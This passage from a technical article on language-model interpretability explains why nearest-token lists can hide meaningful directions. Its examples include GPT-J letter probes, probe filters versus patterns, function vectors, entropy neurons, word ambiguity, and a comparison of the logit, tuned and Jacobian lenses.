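Readable directions also tend to represent a single concept. For example, value vectors were more readable than the sums a layer makes from them. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* goes further and splits a single neuron's weights into several parts, each with its own token list.

Most of these directions came from weights, but that may only reflect what the researchers chose to study. Sparse autoencoders learn their features from activations, and the average GPT-2 XL activations for fantasy, science fiction and sport also had readable token lists after Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the shared mean. Separating the concept from everything else seems to matter more than taking the direction from the weights.

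A third likely factor is the number of tokens that express the concept. Pronouns, foods and words for cold can fill a list of nearest tokens, especially in a vocabulary that stores several spellings and translations of each word. None of these studies compared concepts with many tokens against concepts with few in the same model, and Liu and Deng's spelling test favours concepts with many variants.

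## Meaningful directions that have no matching words

A neighbour list is readable when several tokens express the concept and the reader notices what they have in common. Some directions don't meet these conditions but still carry information that the model uses.

### Spelling instead of meaning

In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, MW and JB trained a linear probe for each letter of the alphabet to detect tokens that begin with it. These probes are the 26 letter directions mentioned earlier. The direction nearest to a token's embedding matched the token's first letter for about 98.7 per cent of the 46,893 tokens that consist only of Roman letters. When prompted with two examples, GPT-J named the right letter for about 96.7 per cent of tokens.

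The tokens nearest to each of these probes begin with the probe's letter. The 2,132 tokens nearest to the S probe all begin with "s" or "S", and the 73 nearest to the X probe all begin with "x" or "X", out of only 78 that do. Ten tokens drawn at random from GPT-J's alphabetic tokens would share a first letter about once in ten billion draws. But a reader looking for a shared topic could take the lists for noise. For example, *Pil*, *paed*, *pitchers* and *planet* have no topic in common, and it is easy to miss that they all begin with "p" or "P".

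MW and JB also trained probes for capital letters, word length, endings such as "ing" and the presence of a leading space. A shared leading space is especially easy to miss because researchers often strip leading spaces before printing a list, which removes the only thing its tokens share. A program can find such patterns by comparing the list with the whole vocabulary on properties like first letter, ending, length and capitalisation.

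MW and JB then tested whether GPT-J uses the letter directions. They changed a token's embedding $e$ to

$$e'=e-k\,(e\cdot\hat p)\,\hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the probe vector for the token's first letter, scaled to length 1, and asked GPT-J for the first letter again. At $k=1$ the embedding has no component left along the probe, but GPT-J still gave the right letter for about 94.5 per cent of roughly 1,000 tokens, only two points below its usual accuracy. At $k=2$, which reverses the component, it was wrong for 25.2 per cent. In 91 per cent of these errors it named another letter from the same token, most often the second. Larger values of $k$ changed more answers, though for a few tokens, such as *contact*, GPT-J still gave the right letter at $k=29$.

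A large push could change the answers just by damaging the embedding. *Mapping the semantic void* found that a big enough push in a random direction destroys a token's meaning, and GPT-J then defines it as something like "a person who is a member of a group". But GPT-J's definition of *hatred* was unchanged at $k=10$, even though it had stopped giving "h" as the first letter at $k=2$. MW and JB also added the probe vector for a different, randomly chosen letter. GPT-J then named the new letter in 94 per cent of 300 trials, or 98 per cent when they scaled all the probe vectors to the same length. Random damage wouldn't produce the chosen letter so reliably.

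However, the vectors had to be the right length. Those that worked were about 0.6 long, while a typical GPT-J embedding is about 1.0 from the mean embedding. Vectors half as long almost never changed the letter, and vectors twice as long almost always changed it but often ruined the definition.

MW and JB suggest that GPT-J must also use other mechanisms to find first letters, since so many of its answers were still correct at $k=1$. Another possible reason is that a probe vector may not be the direction along which the tokens differ.

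### Detecting a property with noise in the way

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained this difference for brain recordings. They distinguish filters from patterns. A filter $w$ extracts a signal from the data, by computing $w\cdot x$. A pattern $a$ describes how the data change when the signal $s$ changes:

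$$x=a\,s+\text{noise}$$

Suppose one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best filter is $(1,-1)$. The pattern is $(1,0)$, because the signal affects only the first sensor. Someone who took the filter to show where the signal is would wrongly conclude that both sensors contain it equally.

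A probe's weight vector is a filter. In another of their examples, two classes have means $(1.5,0)$ and $(-1.5,0)$, and the points in each class are scattered around the mean with covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}$$

The classes differ only in the first coordinate, so the pattern is again $(1,0)$. But the best linear classifier has the weights

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)\propto(1,2)$$

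This vector is 63 degrees away from the pattern. The noise in the two coordinates is negatively correlated, so adding twice the second coordinate to the first cancels part of the noise. This widens the gap between the class means from 3.0 to 4.6 standard deviations.

We can compare both vectors with two invented tokens, one that expresses the concept and has the vector $(1,0)$, and an unrelated one with the vector $(0,1)$. The probe has a cosine of 0.45 with the concept's token and 0.89 with the unrelated one, while the pattern has cosines of 1 and 0. The probe's neighbour list therefore puts the unrelated token first, even though no linear classifier could detect the concept better than the probe.

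Removing the probe direction from these data would also leave 89 per cent of the distance between the class means. If the letter probes are similarly tilted, GPT-J could still have used much of the first-letter information after MW and JB removed the component along the probe.

Haufe and colleagues give a formula for turning a filter into its pattern. For a single signal it reduces to

$$a\propto\Sigma_x w$$

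where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of all the data, with both classes included. With equal classes in the example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.27&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.67\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

which points along $(1,0)$, as it should.

The tilt between a probe's weights and its pattern is large in real language models too. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took residual-stream vectors from step-by-step reasoning and copied them into runs where the model had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict which copies would lead to a correct answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern had almost the same direction as the difference between the two class averages,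 with a median cosine of 0.99.

If a probe's cosine with the pattern is only 0.30, its neighbour list can miss tokens related to the pattern. Suppose a token has a cosine of 0.2 with the pattern, far above chance in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and is unrelated to the rest of the probe vector. Its expected cosine with the probe is $0.30\times0.2=0.06$. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary, a random direction's tenth-highest cosine would be about the same, so the token might not make the list.

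Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions between these two extremes. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a noise-cancelling probe, and a very large one gives the difference between the class means. The best probes scored a random example of the concept above a random counterexample 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means.

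The best probes weren't the best directions for changing the model's behaviour. For truthfulness, adding the best probe direction had 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of adding the difference of means, with both adjusted to disturb unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best probe was about as effective as the difference of means, but directions between the two worked better than either. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the directions were built and tested on matching texts.

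The weakness of patterns is that they include everything that tends to accompany the concept. If the kind sentences in a data set are shorter than the others, the difference of means will also reflect sentence length. Still, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) recommends the difference of means for specifying a concept, after finding that results on a set of bird pictures improved steadily as the directions moved from filter to pattern.

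Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared patterns and filters in image models. They inserted concepts into pictures, such as timestamps, and measured how each picture's activations changed. In every layer they examined of one network, patterns matched these changes better than filters did, while filters separated the classes better. The comparison somewhat favours patterns, because a pattern is a difference of averages, which is already an estimate of the change they measured.

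If a probe's list of nearest tokens is unreadable, a researcher can check whether the probe detects the concept in new text, then multiply its weights by $\Sigma_x$ and list the tokens nearest the result. A readable second list would suggest that noise cancellation had hidden the concept in the first.

### Operations and confidence

A direction can also make the model perform a task on the word it has just read, such as giving its opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied such directions in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave models, including GPT-J, prompts with worked examples of a task and averaged each attention head's output over many prompts. They then inserted these averages into prompts with scrambled examples to see which heads helped the model recover the right answer, and summed the averages from the most helpful heads to get the function vector. When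 they added this vector at a middle layer to a prompt with no examples, the model often performed the task.

Todd and colleagues also compared function vectors with the unembedding matrix. For the task of naming a country's capital, the top tokens included capitals such as *Paris* and *Moscow*. The list shows what kind of answer to expect, but not that the answer should match the country in the prompt. For translation from English to French, the top tokens were mostly fragments. The researchers then built other vectors to reproduce a function vector's token scores. These performed the tasks less well, so the scores capture only part of what the function vector does.

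A fixed list of tokens can't fully describe an operation like finding opposites. A direction that acted directly on the output would promote the same words after "hot" as after "big". Later layers have to combine the direction with the input word to produce *cold* in one case and *small* in the other. We can see this operation only by adding the direction to several prompts and checking whether each output has the same relation to its input.

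Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later studied 12 models and found that performance on prompts with examples depended mainly on the heads that produce function vectors, especially in larger models. They compared these heads with induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and were an earlier explanation for how models learn from examples.

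Harder tasks may not have a single direction that works for every question. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the copied vectors that had led to a correct answer and subtracted half the average of those that hadn't. They then rotated the model's last state before answering to point in the resulting direction. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent, but a direction averaged over all the questions in a task left it at 46 per cent. Their method uses the correct answer to sort the vectors, so each direction may partly contain the answer to its question.

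Other directions change the model's confidence without favouring any word. The model's final rescaling brings its last state $h$ to a roughly fixed length. Suppose a neuron adds a vector $n$ that is perpendicular to $h$ and to all the token vectors. Ignoring the constants in the rescaling, the score of token $i$ becomes

$$\frac{u_i\cdot(h+n)}{\lVert h+n\rVert}=\frac{u_i\cdot h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2}}$$

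The new vector adds nothing to the numerator but increases the denominator, so all the scores shrink by the same factor. The tokens keep their ranking, but their probabilities become more even. For example, if $h$ has length 10 and $n$ has length 7.5, every score falls to 80 per cent of its previous value. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores were 3 apart, the probability of the higher-scoring one falls from 95 to 92 per cent.

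*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that work this way, called entropy neurons. They have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the relative scores of tokens, because they write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. The paper reports them in several models with up to 7 billion parameters. In one case study, entropy neurons reduced the model's confidence when it was continuing a repeated sequence, which limits the loss when a prediction is wrong.

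The neighbour list of an entropy neuron is uninformative because all tokens have nearly the same dot product with it. The dot products can vary even less than they would for a random direction of the same length, which is a warning sign. To confirm that the neuron controls the model's confidence, researchers can switch it off and measure how much the spread of the next-token probabilities changes, then repeat the test with the final rescaling held fixed. If the change mostly disappears, the neuron was acting mainly through the rescaling.

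Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the model's prediction towards or away from one based only on how common each token is. Such a neuron's top ten tokens could look like a random collection of common or rare tokens, but a plot of all the scores against log frequency would show the pattern.

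Directions related to confidence also exist in the middle of a model. Sadeghi and Becker built an "unknown" direction by comparing questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts with questions that it answered correctly at least once. They classed the model's wrong answers as uncertain if it repeated them in at most two of five samples, and as confident if it repeated them in at least four. The table shows how many percentage points the share of "I don't know" answers rose when they pushed the model towards "unknown".

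| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The random direction disturbed unrelated text as much as the "unknown" direction did, so the strength of the intervention alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the models had declined to answer most of the questions in the "unknown" group, so the direction may represent declining to answer more than lack of knowledge.

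### Concepts without a token of their own

Some concepts have no single token that expresses them. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) gives the example of truthfulness. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but none of its tokens makes it untrue. Even when suitable words exist, they may not identify the concept. The pair *king* and *queen* could stand for male and female, words beginning with "k" and "q", or neighbouring playing cards. Nguyen and Leng therefore build their directions from the activations on contrasting prompts, as Sadeghi and Becker did for truthfulness. Sadeghi and Becker's probes separated true from false answers very well, though a reader might never have guessed this from a list of nearest tokens.

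If the tokeniser splits a name or rare word into pieces, no row of either token table stands for the whole word, so a neighbour list can only show pieces of it. *Sorce* and *exhilar* were recognisable in the genre lists from GPT-2 XL because few words begin that way. A first piece such as *Mar* or *Con* would tell us very little, because it begins many words.

For a name with pieces $t_1,\dots,t_m$, the model's probability of writing the whole name is a product:

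$$P(\text{name})=\prod_{j=1}^{m}P(t_j\mid\text{text},t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

If a name is split into three tokens and adding a direction triples the probability of each, the whole name becomes 27 times as likely, even if none of those tokens is among the direction's ten nearest. Researchers can therefore measure the probability of complete names with and without the direction, and include other names of similar length and frequency for comparison. They can also look for the passages that score highest along the direction. If these passages all mention the same person under different names, the direction probably represents that person.

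### The other end of the direction

Sometimes the readable tokens are at the bottom of the ranking. Multiplying GPT-J's S probe by −1 would leave its information unchanged, but the top of its list would then contain tokens that don't begin with "s". About 91 per cent of the alphabetic tokens don't, so the list would probably look random. Any concept defined by the presence of something can have this problem, because most of the vocabulary lacks that thing. With a scale such as kind–cruel, both ends could be readable, though one may have many more matching tokens than the other.

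The sign can be hard to choose even for a direction taken from the model's weights. In GPT-2, a feed-forward neuron multiplies its value vector by a strength that can be large when positive but only small when negative. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated layers, where the strength is the product of two numbers computed from the text. This product can be strongly negative, and the neuron then promotes the tokens at the bottom of its value vector's ranking. A neuron may also mainly suppress certain words, and if it does so with a positive strength, those words are at the bottom of the ranking.

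Printing the ten lowest tokens along with the ten highest takes no extra calculation, and the size of the scores can show which end of the ranking to read first. In GPT-2-large, the highest score would be about four standard deviations above the average by chance. If the highest score is at that level and the lowest is eight standard deviations below the average, the lowest tokens are much more likely to show what the direction represents.

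## Static neighbours and the model's behaviour in context

A token table has only one vector for *bank*, so searching it gives the same neighbours whether the text is about loans or rivers. These are static neighbours, found from the stored vectors without running the model. When the model runs, every layer changes the vector at the word's position, and the result depends on the preceding words.

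### One stored vector for two meanings

A toy calculation shows what the static list for *bank* would probably contain. Suppose the stored vector is a weighted average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, $f$ for the financial meaning and $r$ for the riverside one, and that 80 per cent of uses are financial:

$$w=0.8f+0.2r$$

This vector has a cosine of 0.97 with $f$ and 0.24 with $r$. If *loan* has a cosine of 0.5 with the financial meaning and 0 with the riverside meaning, its cosine with *bank* is 0.49. If *shore* has the reverse, its cosine with *bank* is only 0.12. That is above the chance level in a model with 4,096 dimensions, but any word with a cosine above 0.125 with the financial meaning would rank ahead of it. The top ten would therefore contain only words related to the common meaning, even though the vector contains both meanings.

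During a run, context can settle which meaning of a word applies. In "they fished from the river bank", attention heads can bring information from "river" to the position of "bank". In "the bank approved the loan", the word that settles the meaning, "approved", comes after "bank". GPT-style models only pass information forwards, so the vector at "bank" stays ambiguous in every layer, and the financial meaning can only become clear at later positions.

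The last layers also prepare the vector for predicting the next token. After "river bank", the nearest output tokens may be a full stop or *and*, which are unrelated to either meaning of *bank*. So a vector can represent the right meaning in a middle layer even if neither the static list nor the final prediction shows it.

Currency names give some evidence of how much context matters. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took vectors for countries and their currencies from inside Llama-2-7B and tested whether the difference between the two was the same for every country. The test worked much better when the phrase "You will have to pay in" came before each word than when the word appeared alone. They suggest that a currency name like *real* isn't immediately recognisable out of context. Context didn't help with the capitals of common countries,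 where accuracy was slightly higher without the phrase "She travelled to".

### Meaning and spelling in one vector

Even with the right context, a word's vector also represents its spelling and grammar, and nearest-neighbour searches compare all of this at once. Suppose meaning makes up 30 per cent of the squared length of every word's vector, and spelling and grammar make up the other 70 per cent. If the two parts are perpendicular, the cosine between two words is

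$$\cos(x,y)=0.3\cos_{\text{meaning}}+0.7\cos_{\text{form}}$$

Suppose "boat" and "ship" have a cosine of 0.8 in meaning and 0.1 in form, while "boat" and "coat" have 0.1 in meaning and 0.6 in form. If meaning has a weight of 0.3 and form 0.7, the totals are 0.31 for "ship" and 0.45 for "coat", so "coat" is the nearer neighbour of "boat". With the form part removed, "ship" is nearer, at 0.8 compared with 0.1 for "coat".

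Feucht and colleagues removed much of the irrelevant information with a matrix built from the model's own attention heads. They relied on their earlier study of how models copy text, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), which looked for heads that copy whole words. They gave a model a string of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as *waxwing* (split into *w*, *ax* and *wing*), and then repeated the string. They took one head's output just before the word was due to reappear and inserted it into a run with a different first string. If this made *ax* more likely after *w*, the head was probably carrying the whole word, not just its next token. They scored each head by the average increase over 1,024 names and phrases.

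A similar test with random tokens in place of the word identified heads that copy one token at a time. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the best word-copying heads in Llama-2-7B, its accuracy fell on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Switching off the token-copying heads had the opposite effect, and with 32 of them off, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy exactly. The separation was less clear in Pythia and weaker for single-token words.

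The matrix uses the part of each head that determines what it copies. A head multiplies the vector it reads by a matrix $V$, which reduces it to a small number of dimensions, and then by a matrix $O$, which writes the result back to the residual stream. The product $OV$ therefore keeps what the head passes on and discards the rest. Feucht, Wallace and Bau added up these products for the 80 best word-copying heads:

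$$L=\sum_{(\ell,h)\in C_{80}}O_{\ell h}V_{\ell h}$$

They then took pairs such as Athens and Greece, and tested whether

$$L\,x_{\text{Athens}}-L\,x_{\text{Greece}}+L\,x_{\text{China}}$$

was closer to $L\,x_{\text{Beijing}}$ than to the vector for any other word in the task. Without the matrix, this worked at best 47 per cent of the time. With it, accuracy rose to 80 per cent, about as good as the model's own answers when prompted with five examples. A second matrix, built from token-copying heads, worked better for changes of form such as *code* to *coding*. Feucht and colleagues give accuracies of around 80 per cent with this matrix and 30 per cent without it.

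So a raw vector can have the wrong nearest neighbour even though it contains the information needed to find the right one. That information also lies in relatively few dimensions, since keeping only the 256 strongest of the matrix's 4,096 singular directions didn't reduce accuracy on the selected tasks.

However, this test is much easier than finding a concept's tokens in a whole vocabulary, because the candidates were only the words in the task. The results come from one model, and on three grammatical tasks, summing the matrices of all its heads worked better than either special matrix. This arithmetic also can't represent some relations. If the same step turned *possible* into *impossible* and back, adding it twice would leave the vector unchanged, so the step would have to be zero.

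### Asking GPT-J to define a vector

Another way to interpret a vector is to insert it into a prompt where a word should be. Watkins did this with GPT-J, replacing the word in a prompt that began "A typical definition of" and taking the most probable continuation. In *Mapping the semantic void II*, he moved the inserted vector along straight lines from the average of all the token vectors through each of ten tokens, including *broccoli*, *London* and *trumpet*. These ten, like most of GPT-J's tokens, are at a distance of about 1.0 from this average.

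| Distance from the average, through *broccoli* | GPT-J's definition |
|---|---|
| 0–0.20 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.512–0.526 | "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family" |
| 0.542–0.581 | "a vegetable that is a member of the cabbage family" |
| 0.90–1.00 (includes the token itself) | "a vegetable with a green head and a stalk" |
| 5.9–94 | "a vegetable with a large head and a stalk" |
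| 129–145 | A small green vegetable with a distinctive smell and flavour |
| 400–1,000 | A member of a group of people who share a characteristic |

After centring, every point on this line except the average has a cosine of 1 with *broccoli*. So a neighbour list based on centred cosines would be the same at all these distances, with *broccoli* first, but GPT-J's definition shifts from group membership to a vegetable and back as the distance changes.

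Watkins also moved in steps from one token embedding to another, and GPT-J's definition usually changed about halfway, often abruptly. Between *radio* and *laundry*, GPT-J described broadcasting up to the midpoint, then "a place where people go to buy or sell things", then a place for washing clothes. The distances in this example imply that the two centred vectors have a cosine of about 0.02, so their midpoint has a cosine of about 0.7 with each. A static list for the midpoint would therefore put both words at or near the top, but GPT-J's definition there mentioned only broadcasting.

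In a third experiment, Watkins added random noise to the token vectors. Traces of the original definition remained even when the noise vector's length was more than four times the token's distance from the average. But when he rescaled the noisy vectors to the token's original distance from the average, almost no trace remained for vectors more than about 1 away from the token. Two vectors of length 1 that are a distance of 1 apart have a cosine of 0.5.

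These results fit a simple rule, which is that GPT-J stops giving a token's definition when the vector's component along that token falls below roughly half its usual length. This happens about halfway along a line to the average or to another token. Adding noise leaves the component almost unchanged, but rescaling the noisy vector shrinks it. The rule also explains why about 94 per cent of the definitions Watkins got from GPT-J at 1,000 random points, each at a typical token's distance from the average, fell into four vague themes, such as group membership and being able to do something. Such a point has a component of only about 0.07 along even its nearest token. A static search at the same points would still return ten specific tokens.

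We should be careful about treating the vague definitions as something stored in the space, as *Mapping the semantic void II* does when it describes a "stratified ontology" of concentric shells. GPT-J normalises each vector before a layer reads it, and apart from a tiny constant, normalising removes any overall scaling:

$$\mathrm{norm}(s\,x)=\mathrm{norm}(x)\qquad\text{for }s>0$$

Near the average, the vector is mostly the component that all tokens share, so after normalisation the layers receive almost the same input whichever token the line passes through. Far from the average, the vector's direction hardly changes with distance, but it is so long that the layers' additions to the residual stream are negligible by comparison, and the usual processing of the word can't build up at that position. Normalisation could therefore explain both the stock answers near the average and their return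 at great distances.

The prompt probably determines the stock answers. It asks for a definition, and many dictionary definitions begin "a person who". If the inserted vector gives the model little information, always choosing the most probable continuation will produce the same few phrases. Running several prompts, with nonsense words as a comparison, would show how much of the pattern comes from the vectors.

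### Three lenses for the middle layers

Researchers more often use a lens, which converts a vector from inside the model into scores for the whole vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens. For the residual-stream vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. This is a reasonable approximation near the end, but earlier layers may represent the same concept along a different direction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

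The tuned lens learns a translation for each layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

Researchers usually start with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and train it and the vector $b_\ell$ to make the lens's probabilities $q$ match the model's final probabilities $p$. As *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes, the training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

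$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the two match exactly.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Working at Anthropic, they measured how a small change at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ affects the final state at that position and every later one, then averaged over positions and 1,000 texts:

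$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The lens replaces the remaining layers with this one matrix:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

For a concept direction $d$, we can leave out the final rescaling and compare the tokens' scores directly:

| Lens | Token scores for $d$ | What researchers must fit |
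|---|---|---|
| Logit | $W_U\,d$ | Nothing |
| Tuned | $W_U A_\ell\,d$ | A map to the model's final predictions, for each layer |
| Jacobian | $W_U J_\ell\,d$ | An average of slopes over sample texts, for each layer |

Here is how the extra matrix can change a neighbour list. Suppose a two-dimensional model stores a concept along $(0,1)$ in a middle layer, and later layers move it to $(1,0)$. The concept's token has the output vector $(1,0)$ and an unrelated token has $(0,1)$. The logit lens gives them scores of 0 and 1, so the unrelated token comes first. If the later layers have the Jacobian

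$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

then $J\,d=(1,0)$, and the scores become 1 and 0.

### Evidence that the Jacobian lens reads more

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top Jacobian-lens token across a range of layers was *orange*. In the final layers it was *edly*, the rest of the word. The lens therefore revealed a concept that was in neither the copied sentence nor the prediction.

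They report that the Jacobian and logit lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but that the Jacobian lens remains readable in earlier ones. The tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer, because it is trained to match the model's output. They therefore find it less useful than the logit lens for studying internal reasoning.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gave *been*, *not* and *a* in the lower layers shown, and *spider* and *legs* only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, *spiders* appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. This is only one prompt, but it shows that vectors that seem meaningless through the logit lens can be clear through the Jacobian lens.

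Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he concludes that the Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens. He and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 short texts to fit the lens. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and typing errors but not those for poetry and arithmetic, possibly because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

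Nanda also points out that most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including effects on later tokens. After "Michael Jordan", for example, a model may already represent basketball even though *basketball* is unlikely to be the next word. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the Jacobian lens to the next token, it only slightly outperformed the logit lens in their quantitative tests.

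A test on GPT-2 had the opposite result. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, by a self-described beginner, compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the token the model eventually predicted. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This measure suits the logit lens, which is unusually reliable on GPT-2, but the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to its purpose.

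The test used only 30 texts for the main fit and 150 in a follow-up. The fit was also very sensitive to the start of each text. Excluding the first 32 positions improved the average of the median ranks in early layers from 8,320 to about 408, but that still didn't beat the logit lens. Nanda's team also excluded the first few tokens, because those tokens had unusually long vectors. The GPT-2 result is a reason to check the lens on each model before relying on it, but it is weak evidence about much larger models.

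The GPT-2 test also showed how a ranking measure can mislead. In one variant, which kept only the largest 1 per cent of entries in the Jacobian matrix, the Jacobian lens appeared to perform best at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, only nine tokens came first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct predictions, so a lens can score well by always returning them. *Silent Dissent* (2026) guards against this by counting how often the word of interest reaches the top 100 and subtracting the count for a control word.

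### What averaging can hide

The Jacobian of a nonlinear model is different for every text, and the average may not resemble any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show such mismatches in four open models. They also show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction $v$ of length 1 is a product of three numbers:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

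The first, $a$, is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final states. The other two run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the direction of that effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across texts ($\rho_c$). If a direction has equally strong but mutually perpendicular effects in 100 texts, $\rho_c$ is $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, and the lens shows the effect at a tenth of its typical strength.

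So the Jacobian lens is better at detecting directions with lasting, consistent effects, such as the topic of a document. It will tend to miss a direction whose effect depends on the word it acts on. For example, a direction that makes a model use the less common meaning of a word would promote *river* after "bank" and, where "bat" more often means the animal, *cricket* after "bat". These effects would mostly cancel out when averaged over many words, even if each one was strong. The same should apply to the function vector for opposites.

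Researchers disagree about what the average matrix represents. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) interprets the lens as a linear approximation to the average of the current and later final states, and uses the approximation's errors to explain why it fails in early layers. One way to justify this kind of reading is Stein's lemma, which for a single normally distributed number $x$ says that

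$$\mathbb E[f'(x)]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The left side is the average slope of a function $f$, and the right side is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Ostrow and colleagues object that a model's activations are far from normally distributed, with a few values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Without a normal distribution, the two slopes can differ a lot. For $f(x)=x^3$ and a standard normal $x$, both slopes are 3. If $x$ is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.

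Nanda argues that the Jacobian lens works better than regression because regression includes whatever usually accompanies a concept, while a tiny change to the vector shows only what the vector itself contributes. But if activations were normally distributed, and the final state depended on nothing else in the text, the two methods would give the same matrix. Any advantage must therefore come from real models not meeting these conditions.

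Some newer lenses average less. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes one that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the averages using fitted weights. Ostrow and colleagues propose lenses that pick out effects that alternate from one position to the next and would cancel in a plain average.

### What none of the lenses can read

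All three lenses end by multiplying by the unembedding matrix, so they can only describe a vector in terms of single tokens. Nanda gives the example of a model that writes numbers one digit at a time, which may well have a direction for twenty-two but has no token for it. The lenses also can't describe a change in the model's confidence that leaves the ranking of tokens the same.

A larger vocabulary can make more concepts visible to a lens. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including ones that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Nanda and his colleagues found that the Jacobian lens often ranked these tokens highly when the text was ambiguous, as in puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. When they pushed the model away from the directions for these tokens, it recognised fewer puns. They call the results preliminary, and the push may have disrupted the model more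 generally. But if the directions help the model handle ambiguity, a model with a mostly English vocabulary could have them too, without any tokens a lens could use to show them.

A lens can also miss a property that has a token. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, but *adjective* wasn't among the top Jacobian-lens tokens. When they asked the model which part of speech would come next, words for adjectives appeared as it read the same passage. The model evidently used the property both times, but the lens showed it only when the model had to name it.

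The lens may be able to express only a small part of a concept vector. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for individual concepts from Claude's activations and approximated each with a sum of up to 16 directions that the Jacobian lens associates with tokens. This sum typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. When they used the sum to replace one concept with another, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used the rest of the vector at the same strength. The rest may still affect behaviour that the model does not report.

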